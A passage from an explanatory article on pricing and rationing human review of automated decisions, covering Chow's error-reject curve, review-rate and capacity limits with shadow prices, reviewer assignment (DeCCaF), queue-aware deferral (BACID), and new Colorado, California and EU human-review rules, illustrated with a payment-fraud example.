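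A lower price per review can also increase spending on reviews. If better tools reduce the price from $6 to $4, spending on reviews rises from $4,800 to $7,200 a day, while the total cost falls by $2,600. Judged by review spending alone, the tools would seem to have failed.

### How many cases lie near the cut-offs

Real payments have many different probabilities, so the number of reviews usually changes more smoothly. A $1 rise in the price moves the lower cut-off up by 1 percentage point, because a wrong approval costs $100. It moves the upper cut-off down by 5 points, because a wrong denial costs $20. If there are 300 payments per percentage point near the lower cut-off and 10 per point near the upper one, the system will make about 300 + 50 = 350 fewer reviews. (With reviewers who get 5% of cases wrong, the cut-offs move by about 1 point and 4 points instead.)

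Most payments are honest, so the lower cut-off usually accounts for most of the change in the share of cases sent to reviewers, even though it moves more slowly. An operator can estimate this change from a chart of the model's calibrated probabilities before changing the price. The share can still jump suddenly if the model gives many cases the same score, as a small decision tree does.

### Chow's error–reject curve

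Chow's 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gives an exact relation between the number of cases a machine rejects and the number it gets wrong. Let t be the price of a rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error, R(t) the share of cases rejected at that price, and E(t) the share of all cases that the machine answers wrongly. Then

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

As the price rises from zero and passes s, the machine begins to answer the cases that have a probability s of error, and each adds s errors on average. The integral adds up these errors. The minus sign is there because R falls as the price rises.

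The same calculation works in dollars. When the price of a review rises from $4 to $6, the payment system stops reviewing 1,000 payments with an expected loss of $5 each, so the cost of mistakes rises by $5,000, from $8,400 to $13,400.

Plotting errors against rejections gives a curve whose slope at any point is −t. At t = 0.2, rejecting one more case prevents a fifth of an error, so it takes five rejections to prevent one. In one of Chow's examples, the machine has to distinguish two equally common characters using a measurement that follows a bell curve for each, with the averages two standard deviations apart. Chow's formulas give these results:

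| t | Share rejected | Share answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.8% |

Going from no rejections to 33% takes about three rejections for each error prevented. Going from 33% to 52% takes about seven.

In another of Chow's examples, the share of rejected cases jumps at a single value of t. The machine can identify five-eighths of the cases with certainty, and its best guess on each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. It rejects all the ambiguous cases if t is below 1/3 and none if t is above 1/3. Its error rate is therefore either zero or 12.5%, and the only way to get a rate in between is to reject a random share of the ambiguous cases.

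Chow suggested using the relation to estimate error rates without paying people to check answers. If an operator records how many cases the machine would reject at each threshold, the integral gives the error rate. This works only if the machine's probabilities are correct. An overconfident model rejects too few cases, so the integral gives an error rate that is too low. Chow therefore also recommended comparing the calculated curve with a measured one to test the assumptions behind the model.

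The total cost of errors and rejections, E(t) + tR(t), is the area under the demand curve between prices of zero and t. For the payment system at $4, the area is $10,000 for the first dollar, $2,000 for the second and $1,800 for each of the other two, which adds up to the $15,600 in the table. Making a $4 review 10 cents cheaper therefore saves about $180 a day, or 10 cents for each of the 1,800 reviews.

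### Setting a review rate or an error limit instead

Instead of setting a price, many operators decide what share of cases people should review, or how much loss they will accept from automatic decisions. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that these approaches lead to the same kind of rule as a price. The system ranks cases by expected loss and reviews those above a cut-off. If several cases are exactly at the cut-off, it may have to review a random share of them.

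On the example day, an operator could therefore get the same 1,800 reviews in any of three ways:

- charge $4 for a review
- review 18% of payments
- make as few reviews as possible while keeping the average loss on automatically decided payments at or below $1.02 ($8,400 divided by 8,200 payments)

A review rate can also produce workloads that no single price can. To reach exactly 1,000 reviews, the system would review the 800 payments with an expected loss of $12 or $15, and a random fifth of the 1,000 payments with an expected loss of $5. A price just under $5 would lead to 1,800 reviews, and one just over $5 would lead to 800.

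Limiting the share of cases left undecided is called *bounded abstention*. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) presents it as suitable when nobody can put a precise cost on abstaining and human processing speed is the bottleneck. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also mentions problems where errors and reviews have different units, such as missed tumours and minutes of a radiologist's time. That is a good reason to avoid setting a price at first, although a limit still implies one.

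Bounded abstention still requires the relative costs of the two errors. *MOBA* (2019) points out that Pietraszek's version needs the error costs, though it doesn't need the price of a review. In the payment example, a system limited to 500 reviews would use them all on the payments at p = 0.15, which have an expected loss of $15 each. If a wrong denial cost $30 instead of $20, the expected loss on each payment at p = 0.40 would rise from $12 to $18, and those 300 payments would be reviewed first.

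Guan and colleagues' shellfish experiment shows how misleading results can look when the error costs are wrong. They tested Pietraszek's method with equal error costs and raised the limit on undecided cases from 10% to 30%. Of the rare-class cases it decided, the system then identified 26%, down from 46%, but it also left 73% of the rare class undecided, up from 30%. If perfect reviewers had decided those cases, people and software together would have identified 80% of the rare class, up from about 62%. An operator that judges a review system only by its automatic decisions can therefore mistake an improvement for a failure. The method still used its reviews badly, since Guan and colleagues' own method would have reached 80% with a limit of only 10% for each class.

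A limit on undecided cases also doesn't predict the workload. On another collection of records, Guan and colleagues allowed their method to leave up to 10% of one class and 30% of the other undecided, but it left less than 1% of each.

An operator that sets an exact review rate instead of a maximum may have the opposite problem, paying for reviews that aren't worth their cost. In the river study, Yu and colleagues made every policy review a fixed share of days, including days on which a review cost more than it was expected to save. Total costs sometimes rose as the share increased. If the share is a maximum and the estimates are accurate, raising it can't increase total costs, because the system can leave reviews unused.

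The river study also shows that the best method can depend on the review rate. A model trained on the raw weather and river data ranked days best when reviewers saw 5% to 10% of them. Chow's rule was best at 15% to 20%, and ranking by the classifier's confidence was best at 30% to 50%. So an operator should compare methods at about the review rate it expects to use.

### When the mix of cases changes

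The three approaches agree on the example day but can differ the next day. Under a price, the cut-off depends only on the costs. Under a review rate or an error limit, it also depends on all the other cases that arrive. The table shows how many reviews each approach would require if the mix changed and the operator kept its settings:

| Change in the day's payments | Price of $4 | Review rate of 18% | Average loss limit of $1.02 |
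|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 payments rise from p = 0.01 to 0.15 | 2,800 | 1,800 | 2,825 |
| 1,000 payments fall from p = 0.05 to 0.01 | 800 | 1,800 | 798 |
| 8,000 payments rise from p = 0.01 to 0.02 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

The second row might be a wave of fraud. A fixed review rate protects the reviewers from extra work, but the system has to approve 1,000 payments with an expected loss of $5 each to avoid reviews that cost $4 each, so the day costs $1,000 more than it would under the price. On the quieter day in the third row, the fixed rate makes the system buy 1,000 reviews that save only $1 or $2 each, at a net loss of $2,800.

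The error limit works well on both of those days but badly in the last row. Every payment there has an expected loss of at least $2, so no selection of automatic decisions can average as little as $1.02. The system can meet the limit only by reviewing every payment, which costs $40,000, compared with $23,600 under the price. Even on the ordinary day, lowering the limit from $1.00 to $0.99 would raise the number of reviews from 2,000 to 10,000.

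A price has drawbacks too. The workload in the table varies from 800 to 2,800 reviews. Few teams could handle that change without notice, so on the busiest day the price would have to include a shadow price. A price also doesn't limit losses. In the last row, the cost of mistakes almost doubles, from $8,400 to $16,400, but the system sends no extra cases to reviewers because none of those reviews would be worth $4. An operator that has promised a regulator or a bank a maximum fraud rate can't rely on a price alone.

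In practice, an operator with a target review rate often uses last month's scores to find the cut-off that would have sent 18% of payments to review, then leaves it there. The review rate then also drifts. During the wave of fraud, this cut-off would send 2,800 payments to review, as a $4 price would, instead of 1,800.

### Raising the cost of a missed warm day

In their river study, Yu and colleagues kept the cost of a false alarm at 3 times the cost of a review and raised the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 times. The cost of a review therefore fell from 100% to 0.2% of the cost of a miss. The share of days their error model sent to a reviewer rose from 1.7% to 44.0% and then stopped rising.

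The share stopped rising at 44.0% because the error model was already sending every "safe" day to a reviewer. The classifier's published costs without reviews imply that it missed 30 warm days and raised 58 false alarms in the 1,208 test days, which means it predicted "safe" on 511 days, or 42.3%. The cost of a miss affects only those days, because a "too warm" prediction can't miss a warm day. The other 1.7% are days with a "too warm" prediction that the system reviews whatever a miss costs.

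It reached this point by the time a miss was priced at 100 reviews, the value in the main experiment, because it put all 511 days above the 1% cut-off for a "safe" prediction. The policy had no misses and about 51 false alarms, but it sent hundreds of safe days to reviewers.

Yu and colleagues report that their policy was 19.2% cheaper than automation when a miss cost as much as 10 reviews, and 78.4% cheaper when it cost as much as 100. Both comparisons overstate the savings because they leave the automatic cut-off at 50%. In the second case, an operator could have got most of the saving just by moving the cut-off.

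### If the law rules out automatic denial

So far, the system could approve a payment, deny it, or send it to a reviewer, whichever was cheapest. Suppose the law allows only a person to deny a payment. The system can still approve payments automatically, but it must now either approve the ones it would have denied or send them to a reviewer.

| Price of a review | Reviews, automatic denial allowed | Reviews, automatic denial barred | Extra cost to the operator |
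|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $0 |
| $4 | 1,800 | 2,000 | $400 |
| $6 | 800 | 1,000 | $800 |
| $13 | 500 | 1,000 | $2,500 |
| $16 | 0 | 500 | $4,000 |

Demand for reviews responds less to price when the system may not deny payments automatically. Raising the price from $4 to $13 then cuts the number of reviews by 50%, compared with 72% when automatic denials are allowed. Without review, a payment at p = 0.90 used to be denied, at a loss of $2. It is now approved, at a loss of $90, so some reviews remain worthwhile until the price reaches $90. If reviews cost more than $40, though, the system would approve the payments at p = 0.40 without review, and most of the law's benefit would go to thieves.

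At $4 a review, the law adds 200 reviews a day, which prevent 20 wrong denials on average. The operator's net cost is $20 for each honest customer helped, after subtracting the $20 it saves by keeping the sale. This is worthwhile for society if a wrong denial costs the customer more than $20. At $13 a review, the law adds 500 reviews a day and prevents 200 wrong denials, at a net cost of $12.50 each. The net cost per customer is lower because many of the added reviews are of payments at p = 0.40, most of which are honest.

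These figures assume perfect reviewers. An operator that must have a person review every denial may be tempted to hire people who confirm whatever the software recommends, which keeps the price of a review low but doesn't help the customer.

### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, gives people a right to ask for a review after a refusal. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill describes a right to "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse outcome. The law covers automated systems used in "consequential decisions", which include hiring. Governor Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

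A right to request a review usually creates much less work than a ban on automatic denials. At a review price of $4, the payment system automatically denies 200 payments, of which about 20 are honest. If half of the honest customers ask for a review and no thieves do, reviewers handle 10 cases and correct 10 wrong denials for $40. Reviewing all 200, as a ban would require, would cost $800 and prevent about 20 wrong denials. A customer's request is evidence, obtained at no cost, that the denial may have been wrong.

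This signal is weaker if thieves also ask, and some honest people won't know about the right or have time to use it. A review after the decision may also come too late. In a newsletter article about hiring, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) reports that rules adopted on November 19, 2026, give an employer 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review. By then, somebody else may have the job. An operator should include the expected cost of these requests in the cost of a denial, which raises the upper cut-off and makes a review before the decision more attractive.

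The rules also affect the price of each review. Under them, AI "may not assist" in a requested review, as Staney notes, so the reviewer can't save time by starting from a machine's summary. According to the law firm Seyfarth, draft rules from August called for a trained reviewer with the authority to change the outcome. Where feasible, the reviewer was not to be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. For a small employer, finding such a person could cost more than the review itself.

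Price still matters under the law, which requires a review only as far as is commercially reasonable. According to Seyfarth, the August draft listed factors for judging commercial reasonableness and presumed that some adverse outcomes called for a review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes that presumption as covering severe and irreversible denials of basic needs. This approach is similar to setting a high error cost for those denials and letting the operator weigh costs for the rest.

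An employer can't avoid the law just by having a person make the final decision. If the decision-maker saw an AI score, the adopted rules presume that the score influenced the decision. Staney reports that an employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the employer has sometimes decided against the AI's output also helps.

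An employer that spends ten minutes properly reviewing each of 1,000 applications needs about 167 hours. If it instead relies on the scores, rejects 900 people and gets review requests from 5% of them, it needs 22.5 hours for 45 half-hour reviews. Notices and records add to this, but many employers will probably still find it cheaper to accept that the law applies than to review every application.

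The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Staney adds that the rules aren't yet final and that a court order has paused enforcement. The pause lasts until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

### Opting out in California and oversight in Europe

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Businesses covered by the rules must let people opt out of automated decisions, with limited exceptions. The most notable exception, according to the National Law Review, is when the person already has a right to appeal to a human.

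Opt-outs are an expensive way to choose cases for review, because people opt out before anyone knows whether the system would refuse them. Suppose 2% of the payment system's customers, or 200 people a day, opt out regardless of risk. At a price of $4 per review, about 36 of them would have had a review anyway. The other 164 reviews together cost $656 and prevent about $168 in losses on average. The operator would do better to offer appeals, if the exception allows it, because the system would have approved most of the payments from people who opt out.

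The effect of the EU's AI Act is harder to estimate. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, says a crucial part of the Act's approach to high-risk systems is oversight by a person with the competence, training and authority to do it. Most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to do this or who the person should be, and the cost depends heavily on the answer. On the example day, checking a random 1% of automatic decisions would add 82 reviews to the 1,800 the system already buys at $4, while requiring a person to confirm all of them would add 8,200.

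## When there are too few reviewers

At $4 a review, the payment system would send 1,800 of the example day's 10,000 payments to reviewers. If the team can handle only 600, the system has to choose among them, and a slot in the queue becomes worth more than the $4 a review costs.

### A limit of 600 reviews

With perfect reviewers, reviewing a payment at p = 0.15 prevents an expected loss of $15 and saves $11 after the cost of the review. The net saving is $8 at p = 0.40 and $1 at p = 0.05. The system should therefore review all 500 payments at p = 0.15 and use the other 100 slots on payments at p = 0.40. The day then costs $18,200, compared with $15,600 with enough reviewers and $24,500 with none, so the system gets about 70% of the possible saving with a third of the reviews.

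With one more slot, the system would review another payment at p = 0.40 and save $8. This saving is the shadow price of a slot, and adding the $4 review cost gives a review price of $12. At that price, the system reviews every payment with an expected loss above $12 and none below $12. It can fill the last 100 slots by picking at random from the 300 payments at exactly $12.

Other ways of choosing the 600 payments save less:

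| Order of review | Payments reviewed | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected saving first | 500 at p = 0.15, 100 at p = 0.40 | $6,300 |
| Least certain first | 300 at p = 0.40, 300 at p = 0.15 | $5,700 |
| Random choice from the 1,800 | A third of each group | $2,967 |
| Highest fraud risk first | 200 at p = 0.90, 300 at p = 0.40, 100 at p = 0.15 | $3,100 |

Ranking by uncertainty puts payments near p = 0.50 first, so 200 of the more valuable ones at p = 0.15 go unreviewed. Ranking by fraud risk is barely better than choosing at random, because it uses 200 reviews on payments that the system could deny at an expected loss of only $2 each.

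### Deriving the shadow price

The shadow price is what mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, a charge that stands in for a limit. Let Lᵢ be the expected loss from the cheaper automatic decision on payment i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the system reviews that payment and 0 if it doesn't. The system wants the largest possible value of

Σ xᵢ(Lᵢ − 4), with Σ xᵢ ≤ 600.

Now charge λ dollars for each slot used, and credit the system with λ dollars for each of the 600 slots it has:

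Σ xᵢ(Lᵢ − 4) + λ(600 − Σ xᵢ) = 600λ + Σ xᵢ(Lᵢ − 4 − λ)

The right-hand side no longer links the payments, so for a given λ, the system can consider each one separately and review it if Lᵢ is greater than 4 + λ.

This also proves that $6,300 is the most that 600 reviews can save. As long as the system stays within its limit and λ is zero or more, the added term is also zero or more, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the true saving. With λ = 8, the right-hand side is at most 600 × $8 plus $3 for each of the 500 payments at p = 0.15, or $6,300. The selection above saves exactly that much.

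If the team had 2,000 slots, 200 would stay empty, so another slot would be worth nothing and λ would be zero. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for an agency with a fixed budget for training places or medical treatments. The agency should treat a person when the expected benefit exceeds the treatment's cost multiplied by the budget's shadow price, and that price is zero if the budget doesn't run out.

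Some reviews take longer than others, just as some people in Cerulli's problem cost more to treat. When reviewers' time is limited, the system should therefore rank payments by saving per minute of review. Suppose the team has 2,400 minutes, and payments at p = 0.15 take eight minutes each instead of four, which raises their review cost to $6.40. Each of these reviews now saves $8.60, or about $1.08 a minute, while reviewing a payment at p = 0.40 still saves $2 a minute. Reviewing the payments at p = 0.40 first saves $3,690 in total. Starting with the payments at p = 0.15, which still save more per review, would use up all the time and save only $2,580.

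### What the shadow price means for hiring

Extra capacity has diminishing returns, as Yu and colleagues prove. List the cases from the largest expected saving to the smallest. With k reviews, the best the system can do is review the first k cases, stopping early if the savings run out. Another review adds the next case on the list, which can't save more than the one before it. (This again assumes that the saving from one review doesn't depend on the others.)

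| Reviews available | Total cost of the day | Saving from one more review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $24,500 | $11 |
| 500 | $19,000 | $8 |
| 600 | $18,200 | $8 |
| 800 | $16,600 | $1 |
| 1,800 | $15,600 | $0 |

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases, at four minutes each, can handle 90. Each review saves $8 after subtracting its $4 cost, which includes the reviewer's pay, so hiring one more person saves 90 × $8 = $720 a day. A second hire saves the same amount. The third saves only $230, because only 20 payments at p = 0.40 are left to review, and the other 70 reviews go to payments at p = 0.05, which save about $1 each. Further hires save about $90 a day each, or nothing if a review costs $5 instead of $4.

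So the shadow price is useful for deciding on the next hire or two but is a poor guide to the size of the whole team. A manager who multiplied $8 by the 1,200 missing reviews would expect to save $9,600 a day by filling the gap, but the actual saving would be $2,600.

The shadow price also changes from day to day. In the wave of fraud described earlier, 1,500 payments have an expected loss of $15 each, and the shadow price of a slot rises to $11. On a quiet day it may be zero, and an extra reviewer is still paid $216 but saves nothing. If four days in five are like the example day and the fifth is quiet, the first hire saves about $530 a day on average instead of $720. Overtime suits this pattern better than hiring because it can be used only on busy days. At time and a half, it adds $1.20 to the cost of a review, which is well worth paying when a slot is worth $8.

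### Matching cases to reviewers

So far, we have assumed that all reviewers are equally good. If they aren't, the system also has to match cases to reviewers, and the best reviewer can't take them all. Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints") for this problem.

DeCCaF uses one model of analyst errors for the whole team, with the case details and the analyst's identity as inputs. The model can therefore learn what the analysts have in common from everyone's past decisions, which helps when each analyst has decided only a few thousand cases.

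The operator then divides the cases into batches, such as a day's work, and sets how many each analyst can take. Training doesn't use these limits, so the operator can change them without retraining, for example when an analyst is on holiday. A constraint-programming solver assigns each case to one analyst or to the classifier. It looks for the assignment that obeys the limits and maximizes the sum of the estimated chances that each decision is right. The models behind those estimates give more weight to training cases where a mistake is expensive.

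Considering the whole batch matters because the best reviewer for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana is 95% likely to be right about the first case and 90% about the second, while Ben is 90% likely to be right about the first and 60% about the second. Each has time for one case. A system that takes the cases in order gives the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Swapping the two reviewers raises the average to 90%.

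Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and the nine synthetic analysts and a classifier shared the alerts about equally. There were six scenarios, with two alert rates and three cost ratios. The table gives the results for the middle cost ratio, at which rejecting an honest applicant costs 5.7% as much as missing a fraud. The unit is the cost of one missed fraud, per 100 alerts:

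| How the system handles alerts | Lower alert rate | Higher alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Let the classifier decide them all | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Assign them at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Choose the best available decision-maker, one case at a time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

The average cut of 8.4% seems to be relative to the one-case-at-a-time method, since the published averages for all six scenarios give about 9% on that comparison. DeCCaF did significantly better than that method in five scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. Alves and colleagues credit the gain to modelling the team jointly, but the rival method both used a separate model for each analyst and assigned cases one at a time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

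These costs also leave out the price of the reviews. At the lower alert rate, DeCCaF uses about 90 reviews per 100 alerts and saves 1.18 missed frauds compared with the classifier alone, so each review saves about 1.3% of the cost of a missed fraud. If a missed fraud costs $100, each review is worth $1.31 and the operator should dismiss the team, whereas at $1,000 per missed fraud each review is worth $13.

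The synthetic analysts are more realistic than those in most earlier experiments, because their chance of error depends on the details of the application and on the alert model's score. But their mistakes come from a fixed formula, which uses information that is also available to DeCCaF. A real analyst might phone the applicant, learn from a colleague or have a bad week, which the formula doesn't account for. Like the earlier experiments with simulated reviewers, this one can't show how large or how stable the differences between real analysts are. Yu and colleagues mention later variants that deal with missing labels, the division of work and uncertainty about who should decide, but their river study used a single simulated reviewer.

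The way cases are assigned could also affect real analysts' careers. Alves and colleagues warn that a system like this might give its best analyst the hardest cases, which would make that person's record look worse. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some random cases and judging performance on those. The random cases would also provide fresh data for retraining.

### When cases have to wait

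In practice, cases arrive one at a time, and the system must decide whether to queue each one for review before the later ones come in. A daily limit assumes that the system has all of a day's cases before choosing among them.

Fixed cut-offs can be very expensive when there are too few reviewers. Suppose the payment system keeps its cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.80 and sends 1,800 payments a day to a team that can review 600, oldest first. On the third day, the team is still reviewing the first day's payments. If customers need an answer within a day, every review from then on comes too late. The operator then pays $2,400 a day for reviews that prevent no losses, and each day costs $26,900 in total, more than it would with no reviewers.

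*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that takes the queue into account. The paper studies social platforms, where the shortage can be extreme. It cites 2023 figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

In their model, the platform immediately keeps or removes each new post, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. Each post belongs to a type, such as text with a certain kind of wording, and people view it for a limited lifetime. The rule, which they call BACID, has four steps:

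1. Keep the post if posts of its type do more good than harm on average, and remove it otherwise.
2. Estimate the loss if nobody ever reviews it, by multiplying the expected loss per period from that automatic decision by the post's lifetime.
3. Multiply this loss by a small constant, β, and send the post to the queue if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
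4. When a reviewer is free, choose the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review, and give the reviewer the oldest post of that type.

Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime. With two types and a longest lifetime of 200 hours, β is 1/20. If an unreviewed post of the first type loses 0.5 units an hour for 200 hours, it loses 100 units in total, and the system admits another post of that type when five or fewer are waiting. If a post of the second type loses 0.1 units an hour for 200 hours, the total is 20, and the system admits another when one or none is waiting.

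The queue length acts as a shadow price. In this example, each waiting post adds 20 units to the price of a slot for its type. The queue grows and the price rises when a rush of posts arrives or reviewers go home, and the price falls to zero when the queue empties. The operator doesn't have to forecast the posts or the staffing.

Step 2 also corrects a mistake in cut-offs based on average harm, which select posts for review because their average is close to the borderline. Suppose every post of one type does slight harm. The average is close to the borderline, but a review would change nothing, because removing every post is right. In a second type, 95% of posts do one unit of good and 5% do ten units of harm. The average is further from the borderline, on the good side, but keeping every post causes an average of 0.5 units of avoidable harm per post, so these are the posts to review.

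Lykouris and Weng measure the rule's *regret*, its average loss per period beyond that of an idealized planner. The planner has the same number of reviewers but knows what will arrive, and its reviews take effect immediately. BACID's regret is at most a constant times w√(Kℓ) + K, where w is the length of the time windows over which the planner must balance reviews against capacity. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, the bound grows only about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also construct a case in which every fixed deterministic rule has a regret of at least √ℓ/6, so BACID's dependence on the lifetime is about as good as possible.

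With fixed cut-offs, regret can grow in proportion to the lifetime. In the simplest example, one post arrives each period, all posts are of the same type, and the reviewer can handle half of them. A fixed cut-off has to admit all of them or none. If it admits none, the platform incurs every loss the reviewer could have prevented. If it admits all, the queue grows without end, and most posts expire before the reviewer sees them.

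Some of that second loss comes from reviewing the oldest post first. In this example, a reviewer who always took the newest post would do almost as well as the ideal planner, even with no admission rule. But when cases differ in value, taking the newest first isn't enough. In the payment system, a reviewer who did so would be choosing nearly at random from the 1,800 payments and would save about $2,967 a day, less than half of what reviewing the right 600 would save.

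Lykouris and Weng also simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that used the true arrival rates and staffing levels to adjust the share of posts it admitted. Even perfect forecasts of the averages therefore did not make up for ignoring the queue.

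The model assumes that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows each post's lifetime, and that a harmful post does the same harm in every period. The last assumption probably understates the harm caused by delaying review. If people see a post mostly in its first few hours, a review on the second day prevents little harm, and the platform should keep its queues shorter than BACID would.

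### Reviews as training data

A review also produces a label, which can improve later automatic decisions. This benefit is largest for cases the system denies, because the operator otherwise never finds out whether the denial was right.

Suppose the payment system denies 100 payments a day of an unfamiliar kind. The operator thinks there is a 70% chance that 70% of them are fraudulent, and a 30% chance that only 2% are. Denying one loses about $10 on average, so a $12 review costs more than it saves. But if the operator reviews 50 of them anyway, it should find about 35 frauds in the first case and one in the second, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. These reviews cost about $100 more than they save directly. If the payments turn out to be mostly legitimate, approving them saves $17.60 each from then on. There is a 30% chance of this, so the information is worth about $530 a day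 on average.

Lykouris and Weng show that optimism, a common way for learning systems to explore, isn't enough here. An optimistic system acts as if reviewing an unfamiliar type of post will prevent as much harm as it plausibly could. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the system knows nothing about videos at first. Text posts stay in circulation 96 times as long as videos, so even on the most optimistic view, reviewing a text prevents more harm. The queue of texts is always longer, and reviewers almost certainly never see a video. The system therefore never learns that videos are harmful, and keeps them all.

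The learning version of the rule, OLBACID, adds a second queue that holds at most one post. The system puts a post there when its data leave doubt about whether that type does more harm than good, and the next free reviewer takes it first. Once the data settle the question, that type loses its priority. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic rule never sent a post of the neglected type to review, while OLBACID soon learned that these posts were harmful. The extra regret from learning shrinks towards zero over time.

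An operator could instead set aside a fixed part of the team to label random cases. Lykouris and Weng object that this wastes capacity, because the labelling team can't help when the main queue is long. The single priority slot uses little capacity, and the system stops using it when there is nothing important to learn. But the labels are only as accurate as the reviewers, so if reviewers wrongly reject a certain kind of honest customer, a system that learns from their labels will start to do the same.

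### What happens to cases nobody reaches

The limit of 600 leaves 1,200 payments without the review they would get at $4: 1,000 at p = 0.05 and 200 at p = 0.40. The operator has to decide what happens to these payments, and this choice can matter more than the reviews.

| Default for the 1,200 payments | Expected loss on them | Total cost of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper automatic decision for each | $7,400 | $18,200 |
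| Approve them all | $13,000 | $23,800 |
| Deny them all | $21,400 | $32,200 |

Denying every payment that reviewers don't reach turns away about 1,070 honest customers and costs far more than having no reviewers. A payment can be worth reviewing even when it is unlikely to be fraudulent. At p = 0.05, for example, a payment is worth a $4 review but is still 95% likely to be honest.

The system can also leave a case waiting. This helps if reviewers will have spare time later. If more cases arrive every day than reviewers can handle, waiting only moves the shortage to later cases. If a case waits too long, the decision no longer matters, because the customer has shopped elsewhere or everyone who was going to see the post has seen it.

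These defaults put the cost on different people:

| Default | Payment | Reported post |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Usually the merchant, if the card was stolen | People whom the post threatens or deceives |
| Deny | The honest customer, and the merchant that loses the sale | The author of a harmless post, and its readers |
| Wait | The customer whose order is on hold | The post's targets if it stays up, its author if it comes down |
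| Expire | The customer, who gets no answer in time, and the merchant | The same people as for waiting, but with no chance of a correction |

Waiting is less harmful when the system can act provisionally. A platform can leave a post up and remove it later, and a merchant can accept an order but delay shipping it. A coding agent can usually hold off on a risky command and work on something else, though its user loses some time. But a late approval doesn't help a loan applicant who needs the money by Friday.

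Letting cases expire is especially tempting for an operator that counts only its own losses, because an expired case may not be recorded as a wrong denial, even though an honest customer experiences it as one. The operator should therefore count each expired case as a denial or an approval, depending on what happened.

### Charging people for using review capacity

A person who can use a review slot for free has little reason to hold back, even if the slot is worth $8 to somebody else. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes charging people who submit work to patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Anyone can submit to these institutions, and language models have made submissions easier to produce. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to drafting with AI.

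Naito argues that hiring can't fix a shortage of reviewers for long if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with the workload for only 2.6 years. Capping reviewers' hours protects them from overload, but the backlog still grows without limit unless something keeps the number of incoming cases within what they can review.

Under the proposal, each institution scores submissions by features that software can count, such as the number of claims, pages and references in a patent application. If the features have equal weight, an application with twice the usual number of all three scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. If a submission scores above a threshold or is beyond a person's allowance, somebody has to show identification, wait and show it again. With a base wait of two hours and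 a threshold of 1, the application that scores 8 would require 16 hours of waiting, which the submitter could spread over several sessions.

Naito prefers a wait to a fee because people's wealth differs far more than the number of hours in their day. A fee high enough to matter to a large company would shut out many individuals. But Naito acknowledges that a company can pay other people to wait. If waiting costs $30 an hour, a submission worth $10,000 is still worth sending until the wait exceeds 333 hours. If the submission's score doubles the base wait, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the sender. The wait therefore deters people who send thousands of low-value submissions, but hardly affects anyone with a valuable one.

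Waiting is also hardest for people who are disabled, live far from an office or can't take time off work. The 16 hours spent in a waiting room produce nothing, whereas a fee could pay for more reviewers. Naito doesn't recommend adopting the waiting scheme as it stands, and offers it mainly to show that an institution can ration review without judging what people submit.

Submitters can also rearrange their work to avoid the charge. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. When it raised claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but sought equally broad protection. Scoring several features at once makes avoidance harder, though a language model can rewrite a document to fit almost any set of limits. There are also legal obstacles. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a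 court challenge.

In Naito's simulations, combining the scoring scheme with a limit on submissions per person delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. But the parameters are assumptions, and the advantage mostly disappears if people learn to beat the score within about six years. The limit on submissions is more reliable, since it never does worse than hiring alone in the simulations if running it takes no money away from hiring.

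Charging suits people who choose how much review they use, such as somebody who reports hundreds of posts a day. It suits a shopper whose honest payment looks suspicious less well, because the shopper didn't ask for a review and would be paying for the model's uncertainty. An operator can still use the price internally. If its payment, refund and account-opening systems share one team of reviewers, it can charge each system the same $12 a review, and the reviews will go to the cases where they save the most without any customer paying.

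## When more reviews make each review worse

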